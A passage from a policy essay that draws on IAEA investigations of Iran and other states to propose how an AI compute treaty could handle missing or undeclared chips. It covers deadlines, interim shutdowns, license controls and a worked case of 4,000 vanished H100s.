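Small scale alone should not clear a party. South Korea's plutonium was far too little for a weapon, but the Director General was seriously concerned about what the scientists had been doing. Similarly, a short training run might use only a thousandth of the permitted computation but test a way of disguising training as inference. Minor omissions can also add up to noncompliance. Goldschmidt thinks that Egypt's failures would probably not have justified a special report individually, but that their number and duration did.

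Concealment should count against whoever did it. If a laboratory hid a cluster from its own government, the state's declaration would still be wrong, and the state might have supervised the laboratory badly. But the other parties would have less reason to fear that the government wanted to break the agreement. They could ask when officials learned of the cluster and how they responded, since a government that found out and kept quiet would have taken part in the concealment.

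Cooperation and repair should mainly affect the response to a violation. If cooperating after discovery could erase the violation, a party could train a prohibited model and start cooperating only when inspectors came close. Refusal to cooperate is different because it can prevent the council from reaching any other finding. An agreement could include a rule like paragraph 19 for refusals, limited to discrepancies large enough to conceal a prohibited run so that nobody could invoke it over a few missing chips.

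Suppose inspectors find 400 undeclared H100s at a national laboratory, under an agreement with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the chips could reach that ceiling in about 72 days. The laboratory's logs show mostly climate models, plus one unapproved training run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would have taken about two days. If the power records match the logs and the laboratory hands over the model, the council could find that the laboratory breached its duties to declare chips and seek approval, but that the breach was not material. If the laboratory instead keeps inspectors out for two months and wipes the logs, the council cannot rule out a prohibited run, and could find noncompliance for that reason without claiming that the run took place.

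The council should also have to publish its reasoning on each factor, including when it decides not to make a finding. The Board's conclusion on South Korea mentions the small quantities and the later cooperation, but not the refused visits or the false report of 1983. Written reasons would let the next accused state compare its treatment with that of earlier states, though governments could still favor their allies.

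## Closing questions that cannot be resolved: Iran's nuclear file

When a state's answers stay incomplete for so long that more questions seem pointless, the governing body can keep asking, find the state in noncompliance, or close the file as part of a wider settlement. The IAEA's Board of Governors has tried all three with Iran. It found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, and UN Security Council resolutions then required Iran to cooperate with the investigation. Iran ignored most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The Board closed the file in 2015 to support a nuclear deal, then found Iran in noncompliance again in 2025.

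### Twelve areas and a timetable

In November 2011, the IAEA set out what it knew about the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's program, meaning work on a nuclear weapon. It sorted the information into 12 areas, such as detonators, computer models of a nuclear device, and fitting a warhead to a missile. It judged the information credible overall because independent sources agreed on the technical details, people and dates.

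The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) recounts how slowly Iran answered the agency's questions. Between January 2012 and May 2013, the two sides held ten rounds of talks on how to discuss the questions but failed to agree. In November 2013 they settled on a series of practical steps. Iran completed all 15 steps about its declared program by the end of 2014, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three about possible weapons work.

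On July 14, 2015, Iran made a deal with six world powers that limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The same day, it agreed with the IAEA on a road map for the remaining questions. Iran would send written explanations by August 15, and the IAEA would reply with questions by September 15. The two would finish all meetings and visits by October 15, and the Director General would give the Board a final assessment by December 15.

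These deadlines required Iran to complete activities but didn't require its answers to be satisfactory, so it could meet every deadline and still leave questions unanswered, which is largely what happened.

### What Iran left unanswered

In his assessment of December 2, the Director General, Yukiya Amano, concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and had continued some of the work afterward. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The IAEA had no credible signs of such work after 2009, or of Iran diverting nuclear material to it. Iran denied ever having had a weapons program.

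The most concrete dispute was over Parchin, a military complex. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building at Parchin in 2000 to test explosives for a weapon. In February 2012, it first asked to visit the building. Satellite images then showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five structures nearby and scraping the ground. Iran let Amano inside in September 2015, and he saw no chamber, only signs of recent refurbishment.

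Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Long-term storage should have left traces, but inspectors found none in their samples. New satellite images also supported the earlier indications of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account, but it could not show what had happened in the building. It also concluded that the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything.

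Iran's explanation for its fast-acting detonators also changed under questioning. It said it had developed them to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five. The IAEA found that these accidents were unrelated to the detonator program and did not fit the program's dates. Iran then listed six more that fit the dates, although at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The IAEA judged the detonators relevant to a nuclear weapon but acknowledged their growing civilian and conventional military use.

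Iran denied having modeled a nuclear device on computers, and would not discuss related models of explosives on the grounds that they concerned conventional weapons. The IAEA concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. In four of the 12 areas, including preparations for a nuclear test, the IAEA had learned little or nothing since 2011.

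### The decision to close

The Board unanimously adopted a resolution on December 15, 2015, reprinted as the IAEA's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). The Board noted that all the activities in the road map had taken place on schedule and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item", but it did not declare that Iran had answered the questions. It also agreed to end 12 earlier resolutions on Iran once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps required by the nuclear deal.

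The Board asked the Director General to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern, and it reaffirmed Iran's duty to cooperate with inspectors. But it did not specify whether such a concern could be about the old questions.

Each side could therefore describe the result as it liked. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Finds Iran Did Weapons Work* quotes Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as claiming that the absence of diversion showed the program "has always been for peaceful purposes". He disagreed with some of Amano's other findings.

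### New evidence about old sites

In April 2018, Israel disclosed an archive of documents about Iran's past weapons work that it had taken from the country. An IAEA spokesperson responded on May 1 by restating the 2015 assessment (IAEA, 2018). After re-evaluating its information, however, the agency sent Iran new questions in 2019 about four places Iran had never declared. Inspectors took samples at three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each.

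The table shows the position in early 2025. It is based on the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and on Iran's reply to a later report, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| Site | IAEA's assessment | Iran's explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran drilled flakes from a disc of uranium metal and processed them | The city cleared the site to build a road | No longer outstanding since 2022 |
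| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Buildings for a mine, and a place to defuse old munitions | No longer outstanding since 2023 |
| Varamin | Secret pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999–2003 | A plant for extracting sodium sulfate | Open |
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment | Ordinary warehouses and scrap, contaminated by saboteurs | Open |

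The IAEA could call a question "no longer outstanding" without believing Iran. It dropped Lavisan-Shian because Iran had supplied so little information, nearly two decades had passed, and the bulldozing that had made the site suspicious was so thorough that sampling was pointless. At Marivan, the IAEA stopped pursuing the uranium particles after Iran offered a possible explanation for them, but it still held that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there.

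Inspectors found no traces of sodium sulfate at Varamin, where Iran said it had been extracted. Iran answered, correctly, that the lack of traces did not rule out extraction. But its explanation also failed to account for the uranium particles, which were consistent with a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another.

Iran eventually blamed sabotage for the particles at both Varamin and Turquzabad. A hostile intelligence service could conceivably plant uranium, and Iran has been a target of sabotage. But Turquzabad had several types of particles, including enriched uranium, and satellite images showed people scraping the ground there three months before inspectors arrived. Iran says a tenant was tidying the land for its owner. In June 2025, more than six years after the samples were taken, Iran was still promising documents to support the sabotage claim.

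A question about a working plant was much easier to settle. In January 2023, inspectors found particles enriched to about 84 percent, close to the 90 percent or so typically used in weapons, at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 percent. Iran said the level had fluctuated unintentionally while it adjusted the equipment. Within months, the IAEA judged that the data were not inconsistent with this explanation and had no further questions at that stage. Inspectors already visited Fordow regularly and knew what equipment was there, whereas at the four older sites they were trying to reconstruct events from around 2003.

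### A gap that outgrew its error band

One question that seemed settled in 2015 was about material accounting. In 2011, inspectors found that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from the records of experiments at an Iranian laboratory, where scientists had made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA rechecked the figures in 2014 and concluded that the gap was within measurement error.

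In 2022, Iran dissolved 302.7 kg of uranium from the laboratory, in the form of metal and solid waste, at another plant. Inspectors measured the dissolved uranium, and the amount did not match what Iran had declared. Iran corrected the plant's accounts in February 2024, which removed the discrepancy there. But it also meant that the laboratory's waste had contained less uranium than Iran claimed in 2003 and 2004, so more of the uranium used in the experiments was missing.

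That May, the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the gap, and later that the gap was larger than it had first said. Iran called the calculation incorrect and wanted to revise the plant's accounts again. The IAEA refused because it considered the accounts technically sound.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) explains why a few kilograms mattered. The IAEA had come to believe that the laboratory made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that some of it went to Lavisan-Shian for neutron sources, the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. Natural uranium can't serve as a bomb's core, but it can be used in a neutron source, which needs very little of it. The IAEA could not tell whether the metal had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden.

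The 2014 conclusion may have been reasonable given the figures available then, since a better measurement can reveal a gap that an earlier one could not. When an operator corrects its account of a transaction, inspectors should also check the other party's account. If a data center corrects its register to show that a supplier sent 60 fewer chips than declared, the supplier has to account for those 60 chips.

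### The second finding and the war

By November 2024, the Board had repeatedly called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to resolve the open questions. It then asked for a comprehensive report. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) quotes this request. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, delivered the report on May 31, 2025. It linked three of the four sites to an undeclared nuclear program that had lasted until the early 2000s. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses another of the report's conclusions, that the IAEA had no credible signs that such a program was continuing.

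On June 12, the Board found Iran in noncompliance. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, the finding was for Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. As with North Korea in 1993, the Board did not have to prove where the material was. Basing the finding on conduct since 2019 also partly avoided Iran's objection that the Board had closed all questions about Iran's past in 2015.

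Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran's foreign minister has since suggested that the Board's resolution gave the attack political cover, according to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. The timing does not show that the resolution caused the attack. But other governments may now be more afraid of a noncompliance finding, and some Board members may be more reluctant to vote for one.

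Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. An agreement reached in Cairo to restore inspections lasted until November 20, 2025, when Iran declared it terminated, according to the IAEA (2026). By June 2026, the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, a far more dangerous gap than the old one at the laboratory. JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* cites an earlier IAEA estimate of 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

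The Board demanded an account of the uranium that month. On September 9, it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto action there. Iran argues that it can't safely let anyone into the bombed buildings. That may be true of some of them, but it does not explain why Iran has not sent updated reports on the material it kept there.

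Iran's president said in late September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. As of December 2026, neither an agreement nor renewed access to the bombed sites appears to have been announced. If talks succeed, the Board may again have to decide how many unanswered questions to drop in exchange for a settlement.

### Whether closing the file was a mistake

Defenders of the 2015 closure think that inspectors gained more from the deal than they would have from further questions. Kerry (2015), in *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, welcomed the closure as US secretary of state because the Board could now concentrate on verifying the deal, which banned a return to weapons work. Space Daily's *IAEA board closes Iran nuclear bomb probe* calls the inquiry an important obstacle to the deal and reports that Iran promised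 to carry out its commitments faster once the Board had voted. Defenders think the Board closed only the file on Iran's past, a view summed up in the title of the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran's Nuclear Past, Not its Future*.

Later events support them in one respect, because the IAEA might never have found the particles without the deal. Under the deal, Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016 to February 2021. The IAEA relied on the protocol when it asked about the four sites, and it took its samples at three of them during those years.

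Critics object that the closure taught Iran that stalling works. Iran altered Parchin for more than three years and gave partial answers for three months, and the Board then agreed to end 12 resolutions. The objection is partly right, but Iran also had to accept strict limits on its nuclear program. Another government might conclude that unanswered questions are useful in bargaining, which would also be a bad lesson.

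The other criticism is that the file was closed before inspectors knew how far Iran had got and what became of the equipment. They need to know both to judge how quickly Iran could build a weapon. The pause may also have lost them evidence at Marivan, which Amano's 2015 assessment had already named as the location of a large explosives experiment in 2003. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA first asked to go there in 2019, and Iran then razed part of the site. However, Iran could also have refused a visit or demolished the buildings in 2015.

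Closing the old questions in exchange for the deal's inspections seems defensible, especially since the IAEA had no credible evidence of weapons work after 2009. The Board's vague wording is harder to defend. It would have been more honest to say that the questions remained unanswered and that new evidence could reopen them, although Iran might have rejected the deal on those terms.

### Three meanings of "closed"

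A governing body can close a question because the state has answered it, because further inquiry is no longer worth the effort, or because the body has agreed to suspend the inquiry but kept the right to resume it. The particles at Fordow come closest to the first case. Lavisan-Shian fits the second, because the IAEA stopped asking but still believed Iran had done undeclared work there. The 2015 decision fits the third best, because the Board stopped its inquiry with the answers incomplete and invited reports of new concerns.

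In its June 2025 reply, Iran argued that the IAEA Board's 2015 resolution had formally closed all allegations about the country's past, and that the agency was contradicting the Board by raising them again. The text does not support so broad a reading, and the uranium particles were new evidence in any case.

Iran has a better argument about Lavisan-Shian. By its account, the IAEA closed that matter in 2004, the Board closed it again in 2015, and the IAEA called it no longer outstanding in 2022, but then devoted part of the 2025 report to it. A state that expects inspectors to revive every closed question has little reason to offer anything to get one closed. Inspectors should therefore be able to reopen a question only under stated conditions, such as new physical evidence or proof that an earlier answer was false.

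### An unexplained gap in a chip register

Suppose a state's register lists 50,000 H100s, inspectors can find only 49,600, and the other 400 are still unexplained after two years of questions. What happens to the register would depend on what it means to close the question.

| Reason for closing | Example | The 400 chips | What could reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | The supplier's records show that it never shipped them | Come off the register | Proof that the records were false |
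| Not worth pursuing | A fire destroyed the warehouse and its paperwork | Stay listed as unaccounted for | One of the serial numbers turning up elsewhere |
| Suspended | The state offers wider access if inspectors stop asking | Stay listed as unaccounted for | New evidence, loss of the access, or an agreed review date |

Keeping the chips listed matters because, under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, one gap of 400 chips might be tolerable, but eight such gaps would add up to the 3,200 chips needed for a prohibited run. An inspectorate that deleted each gap when it closed the case would never see the total.

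The missing chips would become less useful as they broke down, but only slowly. If 5 percent failed each year, about 310 of the 400 would still work after five years. Inspectors also couldn't rule out that the state had already used the chips to train a prohibited model, which it could keep long after the last chip failed.

Whether to accept a suspension depends largely on how long the wider access would last. Suppose the state is hiding the missing chips. Ordinary inspections have a 5 percent chance of finding them each year, and continued questioning adds a separate 10 percent chance. Over three years, inspectors would have about a 37 percent chance of finding the chips. If inspectors stopped asking and the state instead offered access that raised the annual chance to 30 percent, the three-year chance would be about 66 percent.

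If the access ended after one year and inspectors had given up their questions for good, their chance would fall to about 37 percent, no better than if they had refused the offer. If they had kept the right to resume asking, it would be about 49 percent. These figures are invented, but a right to reopen questions is worth most when the wider settlement might collapse, as the Iran deal did after the United States withdrew in 2018.

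None of this stops a state from stalling in the hope of a settlement. If the agreement capped the number of chips each state could own, the inspectorate could count the 400 missing chips against the cap until someone explained them. The inspectorate could then close the question, but the state would be allowed 400 fewer chips, so it would still have a reason to find the paperwork.

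## A staged procedure for an AI compute discrepancy

The IAEA questioned Iran about its undeclared sites for six years. Governments looking for missing AI chips might have only a few weeks, because several thousand chips could finish a prohibited training run in that time. Researchers' draft AI agreements include some short deadlines but leave open much of what should happen between the first mismatch and a decision.

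### What the proposals contain

Scher and colleagues based the dispute article of their draft treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time the Convention allows. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the government can ask the treaty's Executive Council to adjudicate. The Council can have technical staff collect documents and hold closed sessions. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or military action.

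The process is meant to be fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before taking such action themselves, but the draft sets no deadline for the ruling. It also sets no threshold below which a discrepancy can be ignored. Only a government can start the process, so an inspector who found 40 chips missing would apparently need a government to take up the case. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

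Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection requires credible information and the consent of every Council member, initially only the United States and China. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and inspect people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

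Harack and colleagues leave sanctions, diplomacy and war outside their scope, but they identify a conflict over timing. The inspecting state wants short delays so that a violator has less time to act, while the inspected state may want longer ones because holding back its data for a while can ease its security concerns.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time. The researchers want anomalies in computing data to trigger challenge inspections automatically, because governments historically haven't requested these inspections when the violator had a powerful patron. They don't publish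 the analysis behind that claim, but the claim is consistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose challenge inspections have gone unused.

### How much time inspectors have

The deadline for resolving a discrepancy should depend on how soon the missing chips could complete a prohibited run. The time left is

R = F / (N × s) − E

where F is the ceiling on training, N is the number of missing chips, s is the speed each one achieves, and E is the time since inspectors last confirmed where the chips were. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The table gives the time the missing chips would need if they started today.

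| Missing H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 400 | 72 days | 2 years |
| 4,000 | 7 days | 72 days |
| 40,000 | 17 hours | 7 days |

If 4,000 chips are missing and inspectors last counted them 30 days ago, 42 days remain before the chips could reach the 10^25 FLOP ceiling. If the last count was 90 days ago, the chips could already have passed it, and even an immediate reply would come too late. Frequent counts therefore matter as much as fast replies. These times exclude transporting and installing the chips, but a state that planned the move could have prepared a building in advance.

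Past investigations were much slower. About nine months passed between the first mismatched samples in North Korea and the Board's finding of noncompliance. In that time, 4,000 H100s could complete nearly four runs of 10^25 FLOP.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses similar reasoning to set the notice a state must give before leaving an agreement. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let a member leave in time to stay ahead. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months. Under either notice period, a state that announced its withdrawal as soon as inspectors found a gap would still be bound by the agreement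 for the next 42 days.

If governments need a week to act on a decision, they have to make it by day 35. Smaller gaps allow more time. About 800 H100s would need a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so gaps below that size could take 90 days to resolve, the interval between register updates in the draft treaty. The inspectorate should add up all of a state's open gaps before choosing the timetable.

### Seven stages

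The procedure in the table combines the draft treaty's short deadlines with practices from nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons inspections, export enforcement and auditing. The table's deadlines are for the case of 4,000 missing chips and run from the day inspectors discover the gap.

| Stage | Trigger | Deadline | Burden of explanation | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record and preserve evidence | A count differs from the register | Day 1 | Inspectors show how they counted | A recount finds the chips |
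| 2. Allow correction | The recount confirms the gap | Day 3 | The operator identifies and documents its mistake | Documents support the new entry |
| 3. Request clarification | Some of the gap remains | Day 8 | The state gives each chip's serial number, papers and location | Outside records confirm the answer |
| 4. Visit the site | The answer is late or needs checking | Access by day 9, visits end by day 14 | The operator produces the chips or their remains | Inspectors identify them |
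| 5. Apply interim limits | Inspectors cannot rule out a prohibited run | Day 14, or day 9 if the state refuses access | The inspectorate justifies each limit | The doubt ends, or 30 days pass without renewal |
| 6. Refer to a technical panel | The evidence is incomplete or disputed | Day 28 | The state and the inspectors both answer the panel's questions | The evidence supports an innocent explanation |
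| 7. Decide politically | The panel reports a breach or an unexplained gap | Day 35 | Governments alleging a breach prove it, and the state shows how it cooperated | A remedy, or closure on stated terms |

On the first day, the operator should give inspectors a digital fingerprint of every relevant log, even if it keeps the logs. Harack and colleagues explain how an operator can use such fingerprints to commit to a large body of data and later reveal only the small part inspectors choose to check. This would ease the conflict over timing, because inspectors would secure the evidence at once and the operator could keep most of it private. The operator should also stop moving chips, except in an emergency.

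The correction stage works like the correction window for first declarations, but it lasts only three days. Removing chips from the register still requires evidence. If the correction doesn't account for every chip, the inspectorate sends a clarification request, and the draft treaty's five-day period begins.

Access within 24 hours is realistic only if inspectors can reach the site in time. The draft suggests placing clusters within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. It also has the treaty's technical body keep lists of approved inspectors, so a state can't use up the time by rejecting one inspector after another.

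The panel needs people who understand how companies train large models, and they may be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A standing list of experts who would leave their usual jobs for two weeks might be more affordable than a permanent staff, though the inspectorate would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the company under investigation. The panel should report how well the evidence fits each explanation, include any dissent, and leave the choice of response to governments.

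### Limits while questions are open

Powering down chips is most useful when inspectors know where the chips are but not how the chips are being used. The draft treaty requires this step when inspectors can't adequately verify how the hardware is used, even if nobody has found a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a whole facility as a last resort, but expect it to be reliable because an operator can cut the power from a single point.

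Inspectors should save the evidence before the power goes off, because chips lose the contents of their working memory without power. They could then seal the circuit breakers and watch the power meter. A milder option is to seal the racks but leave them running, which would stop anyone from removing more chips while the ones inside kept serving customers.

Neither measure affects chips that are already missing. Inspectors could make the operator switch off 4,000 of its remaining chips, but any hidden cluster would keep running. The shutdown would still give the operator a reason to answer quickly, because it would lose about $190,000 a day if each chip earned $2 an hour. An innocent operator would lose the same amount, so the agreement should compensate operators that the investigation clears.

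A licensing system could stop missing chips wherever they were. Each chip would work only until its license expired, and other parties to the agreement would have to approve the renewal. Finke describes proposals in which states can halt one another's AI development by withholding license keys, but assumes that states will not have this option. With 30-day licenses, 4,000 H100s could perform at most about 4 × 10^24 FLOP after they disappeared, less than half the ceiling of 10^25. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls that a capable state couldn't secretly bypass. Until then, the interim limits for missing chips mostly pressure the operator and keep the gap from growing.

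### One case in three versions

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 H100s under an agreement with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors find 96,000. A full count 30 days earlier matched the register. Five hundred servers, each with eight chips, have disappeared from one hall. There are three possible causes:

- A burst pipe ruined the servers, and staff took the remains to a warehouse.
- The operator moved the servers to another building and switched them from serving customers to training a model, without telling the inspectorate.
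- Managers sent the servers to a secret data center and made up a story about a burst pipe.

Inspectors can't tell the three versions apart on day 1. The loading dock camera recorded trucks taking the servers away 20 days before the count, but that would happen in all three. If the recording is genuine, however, the chips have been gone for 20 days, not 30, so they would need another 52 days to reach the ceiling.

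By day 3, an honest operator can explain most of what happened. In the first version, it gives the warehouse's address. In the second, it gives the new building's address and states the new use. In the third, the operator gives much the same account as in the first but adds that a scrap dealer has already shredded the chips.

The answers on day 8 make it less likely that the operator invented the flood, but they don't rule it out. After a real flood, the operator should have photographs, an insurance claim and logs of servers failing one after another. Technicians who plan to move servers usually shut them down in an orderly way. A careful violator could forge the documents and cut the power abruptly, so inspectors would still need to see the hall and what remains of the servers.

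Inspectors use the visits to distinguish the first version from the third. At the warehouse, they pick about 60 of the 4,000 boards at random for an engineer to examine. If 200 or more were decoys, this sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Fewer than 200 missing chips would take about four years or more to reach the ceiling. If all 60 are genuine and damaged, the inspectorate can move the case to the slower timetable. The operator has still broken the rule on reporting moves, and the chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

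In the second version, inspectors find the chips running in the new building on day 9 and have the operator switch them off. The cluster has been out of sight for 29 days, long enough for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Regardless of what is in the logs, these chips could not have completed a prohibited run on their own. The panel then has to check whether they contributed to a larger run elsewhere, using the tests for a claimed reclassification. If they didn't, the operator's breach is failing to report the move and the new use. Under the draft treaty, the operator would also have needed approval for the training.

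Inspectors may not be able to tell whether the second operator was careless or meant to hide the cluster. An operator that gives the address on day 3 is much easier to believe than one that waits until inspectors have traced the trucks. But even if the operator waits, inspectors have the chips and can demand the model, so governments can stop the run without first determining intent.

In the third version, inspectors find no remains, and the scrap dealer has no record of receiving 500 servers. This is strong evidence that the explanation is false, but the panel might still reach day 28 without knowing where the chips are. The cluster would draw about 4 megawatts, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the large cooling towers that help reveal a data center are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel.

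On day 35, governments could still find that the state has failed to account for some of its chips, and that those chips would be enough to complete a prohibited run. They could not fairly find that the run took place, because an operator that really had shredded its chips through a dealer who kept no records would look almost the same. That operator would receive the same finding, so governments should choose a response they could defend if the state later proved innocent, such as wider access for inspectors, a halt to new chip deliveries or a lower cap on the state's remaining chips. If a hidden cluster exists, it could reach the ceiling on day 52. After that, inspectors would also have to look for a finished model, which is much easier to hide than 500 servers.

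### Objections

States could use the procedure to harass one another. Harack and colleagues warn that a government might request a challenge inspection to get access to a place for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The draft treaty's limit of 20 a year reduces this risk, but automatic triggers could use up the limit by accident. In the earlier example of 250 sites tested every quarter, honest operators alone would cause about ten false alarms a year. Visits to check a measured gap at a declared site should therefore not count toward the limit. A government requesting an inspection of an undeclared site should have to state what it suspects and what evidence would settle the matter.

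Inspections could also expose secrets, but the risk depends on what inspectors examine. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data center is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because they would see mostly the layout, the hardware and its connections. Inspectors would learn more from logs and code. Software could check these without showing them to anyone, though the inspectorate might trust the result less than a human expert's judgment. States could also reduce the risk by keeping AI chips away from military equipment.

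The draft treaty makes the problem worse for countries other than the United States and China. Its inspectors are allowed to pass on only relevant information, but its technical body must give those two governments everything it receives. A third country might reasonably fear that every inspection would give both of them information about its industry. It would be safer to give the Council the panel's findings and keep the underlying files sealed unless a party disputes the findings.

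The most difficult objection is that powerful states would block any inquiry into themselves. Under the draft, either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, and a finding against it would presumably need its consent too. The procedure could reduce this problem by requiring a vote only at the last stage. The draft lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes to training thresholds for 30 days without the Council's prior approval, and interim limits could follow the same rule. But either country can veto the technical body's decisions, and both would probably insist on keeping that right.

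Even so, a superpower that vetoed an inspection could still face sabotage or military action by other parties acting on their own, so an innocent superpower would have good reason to let inspectors in. Finke is less optimistic about enforcement and expects that, without control over one another's chips, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finally, a violator that knows the exact rules can stay just below the limit. A state that knew about the 800-chip limit could hide 790 chips and get the slower timetable. But in those 90 days, 790 H100s would perform only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the ceiling, and the chips would stay on the state's list of open gaps afterward. The limit would become unsafe if better training methods made smaller runs dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the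 inspectorate would need to recalculate its limits at least that often. It should also be able to put a small case on the fast timetable if it gives written reasons, for example when 300 missing chips all came from the cluster best suited to training.
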